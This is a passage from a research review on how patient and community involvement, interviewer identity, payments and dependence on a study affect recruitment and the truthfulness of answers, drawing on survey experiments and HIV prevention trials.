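The best quantitative evidence in these reviews concerns who joins a study. *Impact of patient and public involvement on enrolment and retention* (Crocker, Ricci-Cabello and colleagues, 2018) combined studies that compared recruitment to clinical trials with and without patient or public involvement. Involvement could mean anything from reviewing an information leaflet once to serving on the research team throughout, so much of it fell well short of CBPR.

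In the randomised comparisons, involvement multiplied the odds of enrolment by 1.16 (95 percent confidence interval 1.01 to 1.34). If 20 of every 100 people invited would have joined without involvement, about 22 or 23 would join with it, and the interval runs from just over 20 to about 25. Some of the interventions also had other components, which may have contributed to the increase.

The effect was much larger when the people involved had lived experience of the condition under study, with an odds ratio of 3.14 compared with 1.07 without such experience. In the same example, an odds ratio of 3.14 would raise enrolment from 20 to 44 people in every 100. This was an exploratory comparison between studies, which may have differed in other ways.

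Crocker and colleagues had only five eligible studies on retention, and the result was inconclusive. The odds ratio was again 1.16, but its interval ran from 0.33 to 4.14. If 80 of 100 participants would normally stay to the end, that interval is compatible with between 57 and 94 staying.

Higher enrolment saves time and money, but it improves validity only if it brings in people the study would otherwise have missed. Suppose half of a district trusts researchers and half does not, and depression affects 20 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second. The true rate is 30 percent. If 30 percent of the trusting residents and 10 percent of the distrustful residents join a survey, and everyone answers honestly, the survey's estimate will be 25 percent.

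Suppose a community partner raises overall enrolment from 20 to 25 percent. If all the new participants come from the distrustful group, the estimate rises to 28 percent and most of the error disappears. If they all come from the trusting group, perhaps because the partner recruited among its own supporters, the estimate falls to 24 percent, even though overall enrolment is the same.

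## Experiments and comparisons on who asks the questions

A community partner who recruits well changes who takes part in a study. Partners often conduct the interviews too, which might change what the same people say. Researchers can test this more directly than most claims about partnership, by using the same questionnaire for everyone, assigning interviewers at random and comparing the answers. Any difference too large to be chance must then come from the interviewers.

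### Neighbours and strangers in a Dominican town

In national surveys, up to 35 percent of women in the Dominican Republic have reported being sterilised, the highest level in Latin America. Yet birth rates there were higher than in many countries with fewer sterilisations. Stecklov, Weinreb and Sana (2015), in *Family Planning for Strangers*, suspected that the standard practice of sending interviewers from elsewhere had inflated this figure. They tested this in 2010 in a town they call San Benito to protect residents' privacy.

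The researchers hired local women as interviewers, brought in professionals from the capital, and trained everyone together for five days. Each local interviewer then listed the women she knew well and went round the town with a team member to mark those women's houses on a map. This produced a list of 641 households that at least one interviewer knew.

The team randomly assigned each of these households to an insider (an interviewer who knew the household), a local stranger (an interviewer from the town who did not) or an outsider from the capital. They also drew 1,161 households that nobody had listed and divided them at random between locals and outsiders. Because the team made the list before assigning interviewers, all three types of interviewer visited households from the same list. This matters because women with many acquaintances may differ from women with few.

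Stecklov and colleagues completed 1,207 interviews. Among the women in the main analysis, 43 percent of those interviewed by an insider said they used a modern method of contraception, compared with 53 percent of those interviewed by a local stranger and 64 percent of those interviewed by an outsider. The difference between insiders and local strangers could have been due to chance, so the researchers combined the two groups. About 33 percent of women reported sterilisation to a local interviewer, and between 41 and 50 percent reported it to an outsider.

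These numbers could mean either that women exaggerated to outsiders or that they hid something from locals. To help tell which, the interviewers read out nine names of supposedly famous people, two of them invented. An estimated 22 percent of women claimed to have heard of at least one invented person when the interviewer was a local, and 41 percent when the interviewer was an outsider. Stecklov and colleagues conclude that women wanted to seem worldly to visitors from the capital, and that some claimed to be sterilised for the same reason.

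That explains at most part of the gap. Among women interviewed by outsiders, 49.5 percent of those who claimed to know an invented person reported sterilisation, compared with 41.4 percent of those who didn't. Even 41.4 percent is well above the 33 percent that local interviewers recorded. Either many women exaggerated without claiming to know an invented person, or some women hid their sterilisation from local interviewers.

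The outsiders differed from the locals in more than where they lived. Only six outsiders worked on the survey, all of them professionals. A World Bank blog post about another paper from the project gives their average age as 33.5, compared with 24 for the locals. Stecklov and colleagues found no link between an outsider's age and how much sterilisation she recorded, but six people are too few to rule one out.

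According to the same post, most answers did not differ significantly between outsiders and local strangers. Some of the exceptions had little to do with sex. When speaking to local strangers, women were less likely to say that they owned their home, and they expressed less tolerance of homosexuals and prostitutes.

### Checking the answers against documents

The same researchers later measured accuracy directly in *A test of the stranger-interviewer norm in the Dominican Republic* (Sana, Stecklov and Weinreb, 2016). They checked up to 18 answers per woman, mainly by asking to see official documents. Women were more reluctant to show these documents to outsiders, but the answers the researchers could check were equally accurate for all three types of interviewer.

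The equal accuracy is compatible with the sterilisation result because the two concern different kinds of answer. Official documents record facts such as dates of birth, and few people would expect to impress a visitor by changing one. A woman could give her correct birthday and still exaggerate her use of contraception. The equal accuracy therefore counts against any general claim that local interviewers get truer answers, but it doesn't show that the outsiders' sterilisation figure was right.

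Refusals could also hide a difference in accuracy. Suppose 80 of 100 women answer a question correctly when a local asks, and all 100 show the document. When an outsider asks, only 72 of 100 answer correctly, but 10 of the 28 who answered wrongly refuse to show the document. The researchers can then check only 90 answers, of which 72 are right, so measured accuracy is again 80 percent.

### How much a single interviewer matters

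Comparing types of interviewer can miss large differences between individuals. *The influence of interviewers on survey responses among female sex workers* (Harling, Chanda and colleagues, 2019) draws on a trial of HIV self-testing with 965 women in three Zambian towns. Sex workers who acted as peer educators each recruited six women, and the researchers randomly assigned each peer educator's group to one of the interviewers in that town. The 16 interviewers were nine men and seven women, and nearly all interviewed 60 women each.

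For each question, Harling and colleagues calculated the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in answers that lies between interviewers:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

Here $\sigma_u^2$ is the variance between interviewers and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance among women who had the same interviewer. The ICC is 0 when answers differ between interviewers no more than they would by chance, and 1 when all the women with the same interviewer give the same answer.

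Harling and colleagues put the ICC at over 15 percent for most topics. The median across 62 individual questions was slightly lower, at 14.6 percent, but it varied a lot with the subject:

| Question | ICC |
|---|---|
| Ever tested for a sexually transmitted infection | 0.2% |
| Ever pregnant | 2.3% |
| Age | 3.9% |
| Physical abuse as an adult | 19.9% |
| Sexual abuse in the past 12 months | 23.6% |
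| Feels judged by medical staff for sex work | 29.3% |
| Depression score | 37.0% |

An ICC of 15 percent means that results differ substantially between interviewers. For a yes-or-no question, the usual model sets $\sigma_e^2$ at 3.29, so this ICC implies a $\sigma_u$ of about 0.76 on the log-odds scale. If half of the average interviewer's respondents say yes, about a third of interviewers will get a figure below 32 percent or above 68 percent. On one question, about whether a sexual partner had physically forced the woman to have sex in the past year, the share who said yes ranged from 13 percent for one interviewer to 97 percent for another who worked in the same town.

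Variation of this kind also makes a survey less precise than its size suggests. If each interviewer conducts $m$ interviews, the variance of the survey's average grows by a factor of

$$1 + \text{ICC} \times (m - 1)$$

With 60 interviews per interviewer and an ICC of 0.15, the effective sample size shrinks by a factor of 9.85, so 960 interviews give about as much information as 97 independent ones. If 96 interviewers did 10 interviews each, the factor would be 2.35, and the same total would be equivalent to about 409 independent interviews. Harling and colleagues therefore recommend using many interviewers who each do a few interviews. The same arithmetic applies wherever a few people produce most of the records, as is often the case with annotation. Using more interviewers does not reduce a bias that they all share.

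Interviewers can also create a link between two unrelated answers. Suppose one interviewer is good at getting women to talk about abuse but sceptical when they say they have had an HIV test. Of her 100 respondents, 80 report abuse and 50 report a test. A second interviewer has the opposite manner, and of her 100 respondents, 20 report abuse and 80 report a test. Within each interviewer's group, women who report abuse are exactly as likely to report a test as those who don't. But if a researcher pools the 200 interviews, 56 percent of the women who reported abuse will have reported a test, compared with 74 percent of the others, so abuse will seem to discourage testing.

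Four months into a trial in Zambia, women who had reported sexual abuse as adults were 0.92 times as likely as other women to report a recent HIV test (95 percent confidence interval 0.86 to 0.98), which would normally count as a significant difference. When Harling and colleagues accounted for the interviewer, the ratio moved to 0.98 and the interval widened to 0.90 to 1.05, a range that includes no difference.

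They report that the comparison between the trial arms was unaffected, and the estimates indeed hardly changed. But for one arm at four months, the interval widened from 1.03–1.21 to 0.98–1.31, so that result also stopped being significant. The first interval was too narrow because it was calculated as if the interviews were more independent than they were.

The interviewer's gender explained little of the variation, except in reports of who had committed physical abuse. Among women who reported physical abuse in the past year, 79 percent of those interviewed by a woman said a client was responsible, compared with 37 percent of those interviewed by a man. The figures for partners who were not clients were 42 and 81 percent, although that difference fell just short of significance. Women reported recent physical abuse at similar rates to male and female interviewers, but gave them different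 accounts of who had committed it. Harling and colleagues could not tell which account was truer. That would take an independent check, like the blood tests that revealed concealment in some HIV prevention trials.

### Meeting the same interviewer again

In *Familiar Faces, Honest Answers?*, Baseler, Chen and Ginn (2026) tested a much weaker kind of familiarity than being neighbours. They randomly assigned small-business owners in Kampala, Uganda, all of whom had answered earlier surveys, either to an interviewer who had surveyed them before or to a new one. Of the 1,067 owners, 836 took part. Most of the familiar interviewers had last surveyed the owner roughly eight or more months earlier, in a round of interviews that averaged 52 minutes.

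Owners gave familiar interviewers fewer answers that matched prevailing norms on sensitive subjects, such as refugees, domestic violence and HIV. If familiarity had no effect, a gap this large (0.15 standard deviations) would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time, or 9 percent after correction for testing several outcomes. Answers about simple facts, such as the number of employees, and more complicated ones, such as revenue, did not change significantly.

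The largest shifts came from refugees, who made up about an eighth of the sample. With a new interviewer, 64 percent said they felt connected to Uganda, and the figure was 27 percentage points lower with a familiar one. All the interviewers were Ugandan, so a refugee who felt like an outsider had to say so to a citizen of the host country. The difference fits the idea that people are franker with someone they have met, but it is based on only about 100 refugees.

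Baseler and colleagues interpret the shift as greater honesty. They assume that people who misreport their views do so in the direction of the prevailing norm, which seems reasonable, although no one can verify a person's real opinion of refugees.

Baseler and colleagues also tested whether familiarity with the interviewer distorts estimates of a programme's effect. If a new interviewer makes everyone's answers equally polite, the politeness cancels out when researchers compare people who received a cash grant with people who didn't. Using an earlier experiment on the same owners, they found no significant distortion, but the test was not very sensitive. With new interviewers, the cash grant raised the index of agreement with norms by 0.63 standard deviations. The data are compatible with familiar interviewers finding an effect anywhere from about 0.46 standard deviations lower to about 0.28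 higher.

### Patients interviewing patients

A patient who criticises a clinic to one of its employees may worry about what happens at the next appointment. Two randomised trials in mental health services tested whether patients answer a satisfaction survey differently when a current or former patient asks the questions. Wiles, Kay and colleagues (2022) describe both trials in *Consumer engagement in health care policy, research and services*, an update of a review first published in 2006.

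Patients reported high satisfaction whoever interviewed them. In the larger trial, with 530 patients, those interviewed by a fellow patient gave satisfaction scores 0.16 points lower on a scale from 1 to 4. In the other trial, with 120 patients, average satisfaction did not differ, but extremely negative answers were significantly more common with patient interviewers. An earlier version of the review pooled the two trials and found a difference of 0.14 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

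If every patient is slightly less polite to a fellow patient, a difference of 0.14 hardly matters. The average would also fall by 0.14 if 93 of every 100 patients gave the same score whoever interviewed them and the other seven gave a score two points lower when the interviewer was a fellow patient. The extra extreme answers in the smaller trial make the second pattern plausible. Those seven patients' answers would matter most to a clinic that wants to find out about serious failures.

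The evidence is weak, though. The earlier version of the review rated it low quality, and the update added no new trials of patient interviewers. Neither trial could establish which answers were right, and a patient interviewer with a grievance might encourage complaints. Wiles and colleagues' summary table shows how easy it is to judge such results by their direction. It lists more negative answers in one trial as favouring patient interviewers, but lower satisfaction in the other as favouring staff.

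### When patients also choose the questions

Patients who run a study decide what to ask, when to ask it and who asks it. The best-known comparison concerns electroconvulsive therapy (ECT), in which doctors pass an electric current through the brain of an anaesthetised patient, usually to treat severe depression. *Patients' perspectives on electroconvulsive therapy* (Rose et al., 2003) reviewed 26 studies by clinicians and nine that patients had led or helped to run.

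The clinicians were much more likely to find that patients thought the treatment had helped. *Patients' and carers' perspectives on ECT* (Waite, 2013) notes that studies in which the treating doctor asked the questions in hospital were also more likely to report positive views. This may be partly because patients tell doctors what they want to hear, but clinicians also asked fewer and simpler questions, and they asked them soon after treatment.

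Timing alone could produce a large gap between doctors' and patient researchers' results. Suppose that 70 percent of patients call ECT helpful a week after treatment, while they are relieved to feel better, and that 50 percent still do six months later, when some have relapsed. If doctors ask after a week and patient researchers after six months, their results will differ by 20 percentage points, even if every patient would give both the same answer on the same day. The wording of the questions adds to the gap, since a patient who answers yes to "Did it help?" may also say, if asked, that she would refuse to have it again.

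Reported rates of memory loss ranged from 29 to 55 percent, and Waite notes no difference between patient-led and clinician-led studies. If patient researchers simply attracted or encouraged complaints, their studies should have recorded more memory loss. Rose and colleagues concluded that at least a third of patients reported persistent memory loss. The Royal College of Psychiatrists had told patients that over 80 percent were satisfied and that memory loss was not clinically important. Rose and colleagues called this statement unfounded, a criticism that doesn't depend on knowing why the two groups of studies disagreed about benefit.

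A later study shows the value and the limits of letting patients write the questions. Waite describes a 20-item questionnaire that patients designed and the researchers posted to 108 people six weeks after their treatment. Asked whether they would have ECT again, 19 of the 43 people who answered said yes, seven said possibly and 17 said never. These answers are more informative than a single satisfaction score. But 65 people did not answer, so the share of all 108 who would never have it again could be anywhere from 16 to 76 percent.

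To isolate the effect of who asks the questions, researchers would have to assign respondents at random to patient or clinician interviewers, who would all use the same questionnaire at the same point after treatment. Using the same questionnaire would also remove much of what patient researchers contributed, which was choosing better questions.

### When acquaintance reduces disclosure

Some surveys routinely hire women to interview people in their own area, which gives researchers thousands of interviews between acquaintances. These surveys didn't assign interviewers at random, so they are weaker evidence than the experiments, but they cover more degrees of closeness between interviewer and respondent.

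*Interviewer effects on abortion reporting* (Footman, 2021) analysed 20,016 interviews from Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and the Indian state of Rajasthan. The odds that a woman reported ever having ended a pregnancy were lower if she knew the interviewer slightly rather than well, by 25 percent in Nigeria and 32 percent in Rajasthan. If 15 of every 100 Nigerian women would report an abortion to a close acquaintance, about 12 would report one to a slight acquaintance. The odds of reporting to a complete stranger did not differ significantly from the odds of reporting to a close acquaintance in either place.

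Footman suggests that confidentiality may be the reason. A slight acquaintance may know the respondent's family without having earned her trust, while a stranger is unlikely to know anyone close to her. This is plausible, but women who know their interviewer slightly may also have had fewer abortions. Each area had only one interviewer, so her influence is hard to separate from real differences between areas.

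Gentler wording did not reduce the interviewer's influence. Interviewers asked women whether they had ever removed a pregnancy, and also whether they had ever done something to "regulate a period", which the researchers hoped would carry less stigma. In both West African countries, the interviewer accounted for more of the variation in answers to the gentler question than to the direct one. Footman thinks the gentler question may have confused people and forced interviewers to explain it in their own words.

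In the Democratic Republic of Congo, the pattern depended on the subject and the year. Anglewicz, Akilimali and colleagues (2019), in *The relationship between interviewer-respondent familiarity and family planning outcomes*, found that 21.5 percent of women who knew their interviewer very well in 2015 reported using contraception, compared with 34.5 percent of those who didn't know her. Women could have been concealing contraceptive use from a neighbour, but rural women were also far more likely to know their interviewer, and they may simply use less contraception. In 2016, after adjusting for residence, education and other differences, the researchers found that women who knew their interviewer well were more likely to report using it. In both years, women who knew her very well reported having first had sex at a younger age, at least before adjustment. It would be odd for the same woman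 to be franker with a neighbour about her first sexual experience and more guarded about contraception, so at least some of these gaps probably reflect real differences between the women.

How well the interviewer and respondent know each other is therefore a poor guide to which way answers will shift, but the topic is a better guide to whether they will shift at all. In Footman's three surveys, the interviewer accounted for 3 to 7 percent of the variation in whether women said they had ever given birth, and 8 to 22 percent of the variation in whether they said they were using contraception. An interviewer from the neighbourhood can often see who has children, but she knows who takes the pill only if the respondent tells her.

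## Studies that checked whether participants answered truthfully

Most experiments on interviewers can show that answers changed, but not which answers were true. To find that out, researchers need something to compare the answers with. Some have used a group of people who had no reason to lie, and others have used blood tests.

### Payment that depends on an answer

Fernandez Lynch, Joffe and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Financial Incentives and Participant Deception About Study Eligibility*, tested whether people lie to qualify for a paid study. They invited members of a nationally representative American panel to a one-minute online survey about vaccines, and 2,275 people responded. They randomly divided them into seven groups. In the control group, anyone who had ever had a vaccine could take part for $5, so nearly everyone qualified. Three groups were open only to people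 who had had a flu vaccine in the past six months, and the other three only to people who had not. Within each set of three, one group was offered $5, one $10 and one $20. The invitation stated the payment, but people learned the eligibility rule only after clicking the link.

All seven groups answered the same question about flu vaccination. In the control group, 52.2 percent reported a recent vaccine. Their payment didn't depend on the answer, so they had no reason to lie. In the group where vaccinated people were offered $5, 63.1 percent reported one. If that group's true rate was also 52.2 percent, the extra 10.9 points came from the 47.8 percent who were unvaccinated, so about 22.8 percent of the unvaccinated people lied. In the group where unvaccinated people were offered $5, only 46.5 percent reported a vaccine, which implies that 10.9 percent of the vaccinated people lied. Across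 the six groups other than the control, estimates of the share of ineligible people who lied ranged from 10.5 to 22.8 percent.

Nobody caught an individual in a lie, and these estimates depend heavily on the control group's figure, which could easily be a few points out. If the true vaccination rate were 55 percent, the two $5 estimates would be 18 and 15 percent. Comparing the paired groups directly avoids this problem. Let $v$ be the true vaccination rate and $p$ the share of ineligible people who lie, and assume that $p$ is the same in both directions. The difference between the two reported rates is then

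$$[v + p(1 - v)] - [v - pv] = p$$

so the true vaccination rate drops out. By this calculation, 16.6 percent of ineligible people lied for $5, 21.0 percent for $10 and 15.4 percent for $20.

Quadrupling the payment did not noticeably increase lying, although the groups were too small to rule out a rise of up to about 10 percentage points. The control group received the same $5 as two of the other groups, and answers differed only where payment depended on them. Paying less may therefore save money without making participants more honest. Removing the condition would remove the reason to lie, but a study of vaccinated people has to exclude everyone else. Fernandez Lynch and colleagues recommend checking eligibility against objective evidence whenever possible. Paying annotators for agreement is harder to defend on these grounds, because their pay then depends on the judgement that the developer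 wants to measure.

Every group was offered money, so the experiment can't show how people would have answered if the survey had been unpaid. Some may have lied because they wanted to be helpful, though it seems unlikely that so many would lie to take an unpaid survey about vaccines. The survey also took only a minute and carried no risk of being caught, whereas lying about eligibility or side effects in a drug trial could harm the person who lies. Fernandez Lynch and colleagues cite interviews indicating that pay could influence whether healthy trial volunteers reported side effects, but that some would give up money if staying silent endangered their safety or the trial's results.

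People who lie to get into a study may keep lying during it. Everyone who qualified for the vaccine survey rated three statements about vaccines, which gave each person a score from 1 (most hesitant) to 5 (least hesitant). In the control group, people without a recent flu vaccine averaged 3.58 and people with one averaged 3.87. In the groups that accepted only unvaccinated people, about 13 percent of those admitted must actually have been vaccinated. Honest answers from them should have raised the average to about 3.62, but it was 3.43. This only weakly suggests that some of them pretended to be sceptical of vaccines, because the difference from the control group fell just short of statistical significance and the groups that accepted only vaccinated people showed no similar pattern.

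Larger payments can bring more people into a study even if they don't affect honesty. Halpern, Volpp and colleagues tested this in two real trials in *Effectiveness and ethics of incentives for research participation* (2021). One trial offered people with depression help to quit smoking, and the other encouraged hospital patients to walk. According to Physician's Weekly, 22 percent of people joined the smoking trial without payment, and 36 percent joined at the next level of payment. A later analysis, *Financial incentives to address representativeness in randomized clinical trials* (2026), notes that payment raised enrolment in only one of the two trials. Payment didn't make people less sensitive to the risks or draw in the poor disproportionately in either trial. Neither trial checked whether participants told the truth after they joined.

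Ethicists disagree about how much researchers should offer participants. In *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives*, Al, Brehaut and colleagues (2026) distinguish between money that covers expenses, money that compensates for time and inconvenience, and money meant only to persuade people to take part. They suggest limiting the last kind to about €100 until there is better evidence, because a larger sum might draw in people who need the money but would rather not take part. They don't base the limit on preventing lies, because they are uncertain whether smaller incentives would prevent them.

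### Impostors in paid online studies

The vaccine survey used a panel whose members each received a personal invitation and a single-use password. Many health studies now recruit through open online advertisements, where one person can apply under several names. A larger payment might attract more fraudsters to such a study even if it would not make an ordinary panel member less honest.

*Safeguarding Online Research in Eating Disorders Against Fraud* cites a 2025 review in which 18 of 23 health studies that recruited online had encountered fraudulent responses. Another review, of 36 online studies, found that the share of data researchers reported as usable had fallen from 75 to 10 percent. Researchers who discover fraud have more reason to write about it, so these figures probably overstate the problem in the typical study. But AI agents can now complete surveys with responses that are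 hard to distinguish from a person's, so a fluent, plausible answer is no longer good evidence of a genuine participant.

Fraud matters most when few people qualify. In the vaccine survey, about half of the panel was eligible under each rule, and roughly one in six of the people who got in had lied. Suppose instead that only 5 of every 100 people who see an advertisement are eligible, all 5 apply, and 20 percent of the other 95 pretend to be eligible. The study will then receive 5 genuine applicants and 19 impostors, so impostors will make up 79 percent of its sample, even though most people who saw the advertisement were honest. A developer who advertises for cardiologists and takes applicants at their word has the same problem. *Flagged for Fraud* describes three online studies of dementia care in which researchers identified impostors. The studies paid $100 to $150 in gift cards, and one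 was recruiting hospital clinicians as well as family carers.

Community approval alone does not keep impostors out of a study. *Detecting and Preventing Fraudulent Participation in Qualitative Research* describes a study about increasing the participation of American Indian, Black and Hispanic people in research that uses biological samples. A tribal research review board had approved the study, and participants received a $50 gift card. Staff at the Boston site became suspicious because so many applicants gave internet phone numbers and sounded alike on the phone. An impostor in such a study could speak for a community he doesn't belong to. Paid advisory roles are also vulnerable. *A call for action on imposter participants* lists public involvement among the activities that attract impostors.

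Screening can also exclude genuine participants. *Engagement and Influence of Food-Related Videos on Social Media* describes two online focus groups in Britain in which the researchers suspected seven people of lying about their eligibility. Some gave vague answers, seemed not to know British supermarkets, or sent emails with timestamps from other time zones. The researchers did not exclude anyone just for being interested in the payment or keeping their camera off. This seems right, because someone who is short of money has an honest reason to ask when they will be paid.

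### Self-reports and drug levels in two HIV trials

People can also depend on a study for benefits other than money. VOICE was a trial of pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), in which people without HIV take drugs to avoid catching it. Between 2009 and 2012, it enrolled 5,029 women in South Africa, Uganda and Zimbabwe and asked them to take tablets or use a vaginal gel every day. Some received an active drug and others a placebo.

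Staff interviewed the women each month and counted the tablets or gel applicators they brought back. Every three months, the women also answered recorded questions privately on a computer. After the trial, laboratories tested stored samples from a random group of women who had received active products. Van der Straten, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Divergent adherence estimates with pharmacokinetic and behavioural measures in the MTN-003 (VOICE) study*, compared the results for 314 women in the tablet group and 158 in the gel group. They used one visit per woman:

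| Measure of non-use | Tablets | Gel |
|---|---|---|
| Drug level indicated no use in the past week | 69% | 65% |
| Woman reported no use in the past week, face to face | 4% | 2% |
| Woman reported no use in the past week, by computer | 6% | 6% |
| Returned products indicated use on 75% of days or fewer in the past month | 8% | 6% |

In the tablet group, 295 women said face to face that they had taken at least one dose in the past week, but 67 percent of them had no sign of the drug in their blood. All 11 women who reported taking none were telling the truth. Reports of not taking the tablets were therefore much more reliable than reports of taking them.

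Letting women answer privately on a computer barely helped. Of those with no sign of recent use, about 5 percent told an interviewer they had not used the product, and about 9 percent said so on a computer. Counting returned products was also unreliable, since a woman could throw tablets away before her appointment. Van der Straten and colleagues combined all three measures in a statistical model, but it was still poor at identifying non-users. Given one woman with no sign of use and one who had used the product, the model would pick out the non-user 63 percent of the time for tablets and 59 percent for gel, compared with 50 percent by chance.

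Agot, Taylor and colleagues (2014), in *Accuracy of Self-Report and Pill-Count Measures of Adherence*, found the same problem in FEM-PrEP, a trial of 2,120 women in Kenya, South Africa and Tanzania. They tested samples from 150 women over nearly 1,200 visits. At 95 percent of visits, women said they had taken a tablet on at least six of the past seven days, but drug levels supported only 38 percent of these claims. The interviewers told the women that they didn't expect perfect use and would not be upset by missed doses. Different staff counselled the women and encouraged them to take the tablets.

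Most errors in the blood tests would hide non-use. Both trials measured the drug tenofovir, half of which leaves the blood in about nine hours, so a woman who took a single tablet just before her appointment could look like a regular user. Agot and colleagues therefore think they may have underestimated misreporting.

Researchers could detect untruthful answers because a drug leaves traces in the body. A developer can similarly check a rater by mixing in factual questions with known answers, but no such test exists for whether she really prefers one answer to another.

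### How the reports hid the reason the trial failed

VOICE found that none of its products reduced HIV infections. The main analysis counted every woman in the group she was assigned to, whether or not she used her assigned product. This standard practice preserves the benefits of random assignment, but it means a drug can fail in a trial either because it doesn't work or because people don't take it.

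The women in VOICE reported taking about 90 percent of their doses, but laboratories found tenofovir in only 29 percent of samples from the group assigned to Truvada, a tablet that contains it. Such low use makes a drug's effect much harder to detect. Suppose that tablets prevent 90 percent of infections in women who take them, and that all the women face the same risk. If 90 percent of the women take the tablets, infections should fall by 81 percent, but if only 30 percent take them, the fall should be 27 percent.

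*A systematic review of adherence to oral pre-exposure prophylaxis for HIV* (Sidebottom, Ekström and Strömdahl, 2018) reports that Truvada increased infections in VOICE by an estimated 4 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a 49 percent increase to a 27 percent reduction. If the self-reports were true, Truvada didn't protect these women, because the 81 percent reduction expected from a drug that works well is far outside that interval. If only 30 percent of the women took it, the result is just compatible with a drug that works well.

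Low use may not fully explain the result. Sidebottom and colleagues note that much less tenofovir reaches cervical tissue than rectal tissue, so women may need a higher dose than men for the same protection. But nobody could properly weigh the two explanations without knowing who had taken the drug. The trial's safety board stopped the tenofovir tablets and the gel in late 2011 because they showed no sign of working, and the drug tests came only after the trial. If staff had tested even a small random sample from the start, they could have discovered that most women were not using the products and asked them why during the trial.

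### Why women misreported

In interviews after the trial, women commonly said they had joined and stayed in VOICE for free health care and regular HIV tests. *Understanding women's motivations to participate in MTN-003/VOICE* (Katz, Mensch and colleagues, 2019) reports that few mentioned the money they received. One Ugandan woman stayed despite itching from the gel because she wanted access to treatment. On an exit questionnaire, the most common reason for taking part was altruistic, but in the interviews many women who gave altruistic reasons also wanted the health benefits. Those benefits help explain how VOICE kept over 90 percent of its participants when only about a third used the products. They also gave women a reason to hide non-use if they thought they would lose their place by admitting it.

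In FEM-PrEP, only 2 of 54 women who had caught HIV during the trial said they had ever misreported their use of the study drug, along with 3 of 63 who had not caught it and 10 of 54 who were interviewed as the trial closed. The main reasons they gave were fear of being scolded and fear of being dropped from the study. FEM-PrEP's evidence for these motives therefore comes from at most 15 women, and the drug tests show that many others must have misreported without admitting it.

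People may admit more when asked in a different way or place. In *Perspectives of US women participating in a candidate PrEP study*, 21 percent of 130 women told a computer that they had deliberately overstated their PrEP use at least some of the time.

Fear of removal was probably not the main motive, because women do not seem to have become more honest once they had nothing to lose. *Reporting of Adherence in the VOICE Trial* (Mensch, Brown and colleagues, 2016) covers 2,321 women who were leaving VOICE. Staff told them that some products might have failed because women hadn't used them every day, and asked them to be honest. Even so, 49 percent said they had never missed a dose, though only 35 percent had reported perfect use throughout the trial. More than half of those who claimed perfect use at the end had earlier admitted to skipping doses.

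Forgetting could explain part of that difference, since women had about 15 visits on average at which to mention a missed dose, but only one final interview. It is a less convincing explanation for why women reported about the same number of missed days whether staff asked about the past week or a typical month, when the monthly number should have been about four times as large. They may have picked a small number that sounded acceptable without trying to count.

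In a follow-up study called VOICE-D, the researchers interviewed 171 former participants. Musara, Montgomery and colleagues (2018), in *How Presentation of Drug Detection Results Changed Reports of Product Adherence*, analysed what 44 women said before and after seeing their own drug results. The first interviews took place after the trial had ended, away from the clinics, and with staff who had not worked on VOICE, but 39 of the 44 women still reported using the products more than their results indicated.

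After seeing the results, 36 of those 39 women changed their accounts. One woman in Uganda had first said that she inserted the gel every evening when the call to prayer began, but later said that it had caused inflammation and that she had not used it. Twenty-one of the 36 now explained their own non-use with a reason they had earlier attributed to other women. Asking about other participants may therefore be a good way to learn about problems that people won't admit to having themselves.

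The striking change in the women's accounts may not be due only to seeing their results, because the interview questions had also changed. In the second interviews, staff asked women with low drug levels to give all the reasons they had not been able to take their products. A woman who had used them would have had to contradict both the interviewer and the laboratory results. One of the three women who stood by their accounts did this, explaining that her husband insisted on sex straight after she inserted the gel, so it leaked out. Musara and colleagues had no comparison group that heard the new questions without seeing any results, so they could not separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the results.

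Former participants gave many reasons for misreporting besides fear of removal. *Misreporting of Product Adherence in the MTN-003/VOICE Trial for HIV Prevention* lists wanting to look good to staff, wanting to avoid extra counselling, distrusting the researchers, and finding it easy to get away with. Wanting to look good would also explain why so many women kept overstating their product use after the trial ended.

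Participants sometimes became more candid over repeated interviews. In *Women's Experiences with Oral and Vaginal Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis* (van der Straten, Stadler and colleagues, 2014), researchers interviewed 102 women in Johannesburg while VOICE was still running. Few admitted to lasting non-use, but nearly all knew or had heard of others who did not use the products daily. The researchers met 21 of the women two to four times over a year. One of them at first stressed the importance of taking the tablets every day, but by the last interview she admitted that she had stopped some time before. This is consistent with the experiment in Kampala, where business owners seemed franker with interviewers they had met before.

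### Trials where the gap was small

In some PrEP trials, self-reports and drug tests agreed much more closely. Sidebottom and colleagues collected these figures for trials of Truvada. "Drug detected" is the percentage among participants who did not catch HIV.

| Trial | Participants | Reported use | Drug detected | Reduction in HIV infections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners PrEP | Couples in Kenya and Uganda, one partner with HIV | 92% (pill count) | 82% | 75% |
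| TDF2 | Heterosexual men and women in Botswana | 94% | 80% | 62% |
| iPrEx | Men who have sex with men, and transgender women, in several countries | 95% | 51% | 44% |
| FEM-PrEP | Women in Kenya, South Africa and Tanzania | 95% | 24% | 6% |
| VOICE | Women in South Africa, Uganda and Zimbabwe | 90% | 29% | −4% |

Reported use ranges only from 90 to 95 percent across the trials, while use measured by drug tests ranges from 24 to 82 percent. No one could have predicted from the reports alone which trials would succeed.

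Reports in Partners PrEP and TDF2 may have been more accurate because more participants took the drug, not because they were more honest. If participants in every trial claim about 94 percent use, the gap between reported and actual use will be 14 points where 80 percent take the drug and 70 points where 24 percent do. Couples in Partners PrEP had an obvious reason to take it, since one partner already had HIV. A small gap suggests that a trial's data are accurate, but it is weak evidence that participants would have admitted to not taking the drug.

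VOICE and FEM-PrEP were not participatory research. The Johannesburg site of VOICE had a community advisory board, but having one does not mean the community shared in decisions. These trials show how inaccurate self-reports can be when people depend on a study, but they did not test whether sharing power would prevent this. To test that, researchers could randomly assign some clinics to have a community body guarantee health care to anyone who stops using the product or leaves the trial, then compare women's reports with their drug levels.

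Friendlier staff would probably not be enough to get participants to answer truthfully. All 36 women who changed their accounts in VOICE-D said they had a good relationship with the trial's staff, and believed the relationship had not affected what they reported.

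## Case histories of patients and tribes gaining or lacking control

Drug tests in VOICE showed that some of the answers to a question researchers had asked were false. In most trials for rheumatoid arthritis, an autoimmune disease that inflames the joints, researchers for years did not ask about one of the most common symptoms. That began to change after patients joined the group that recommends what the trials should measure.

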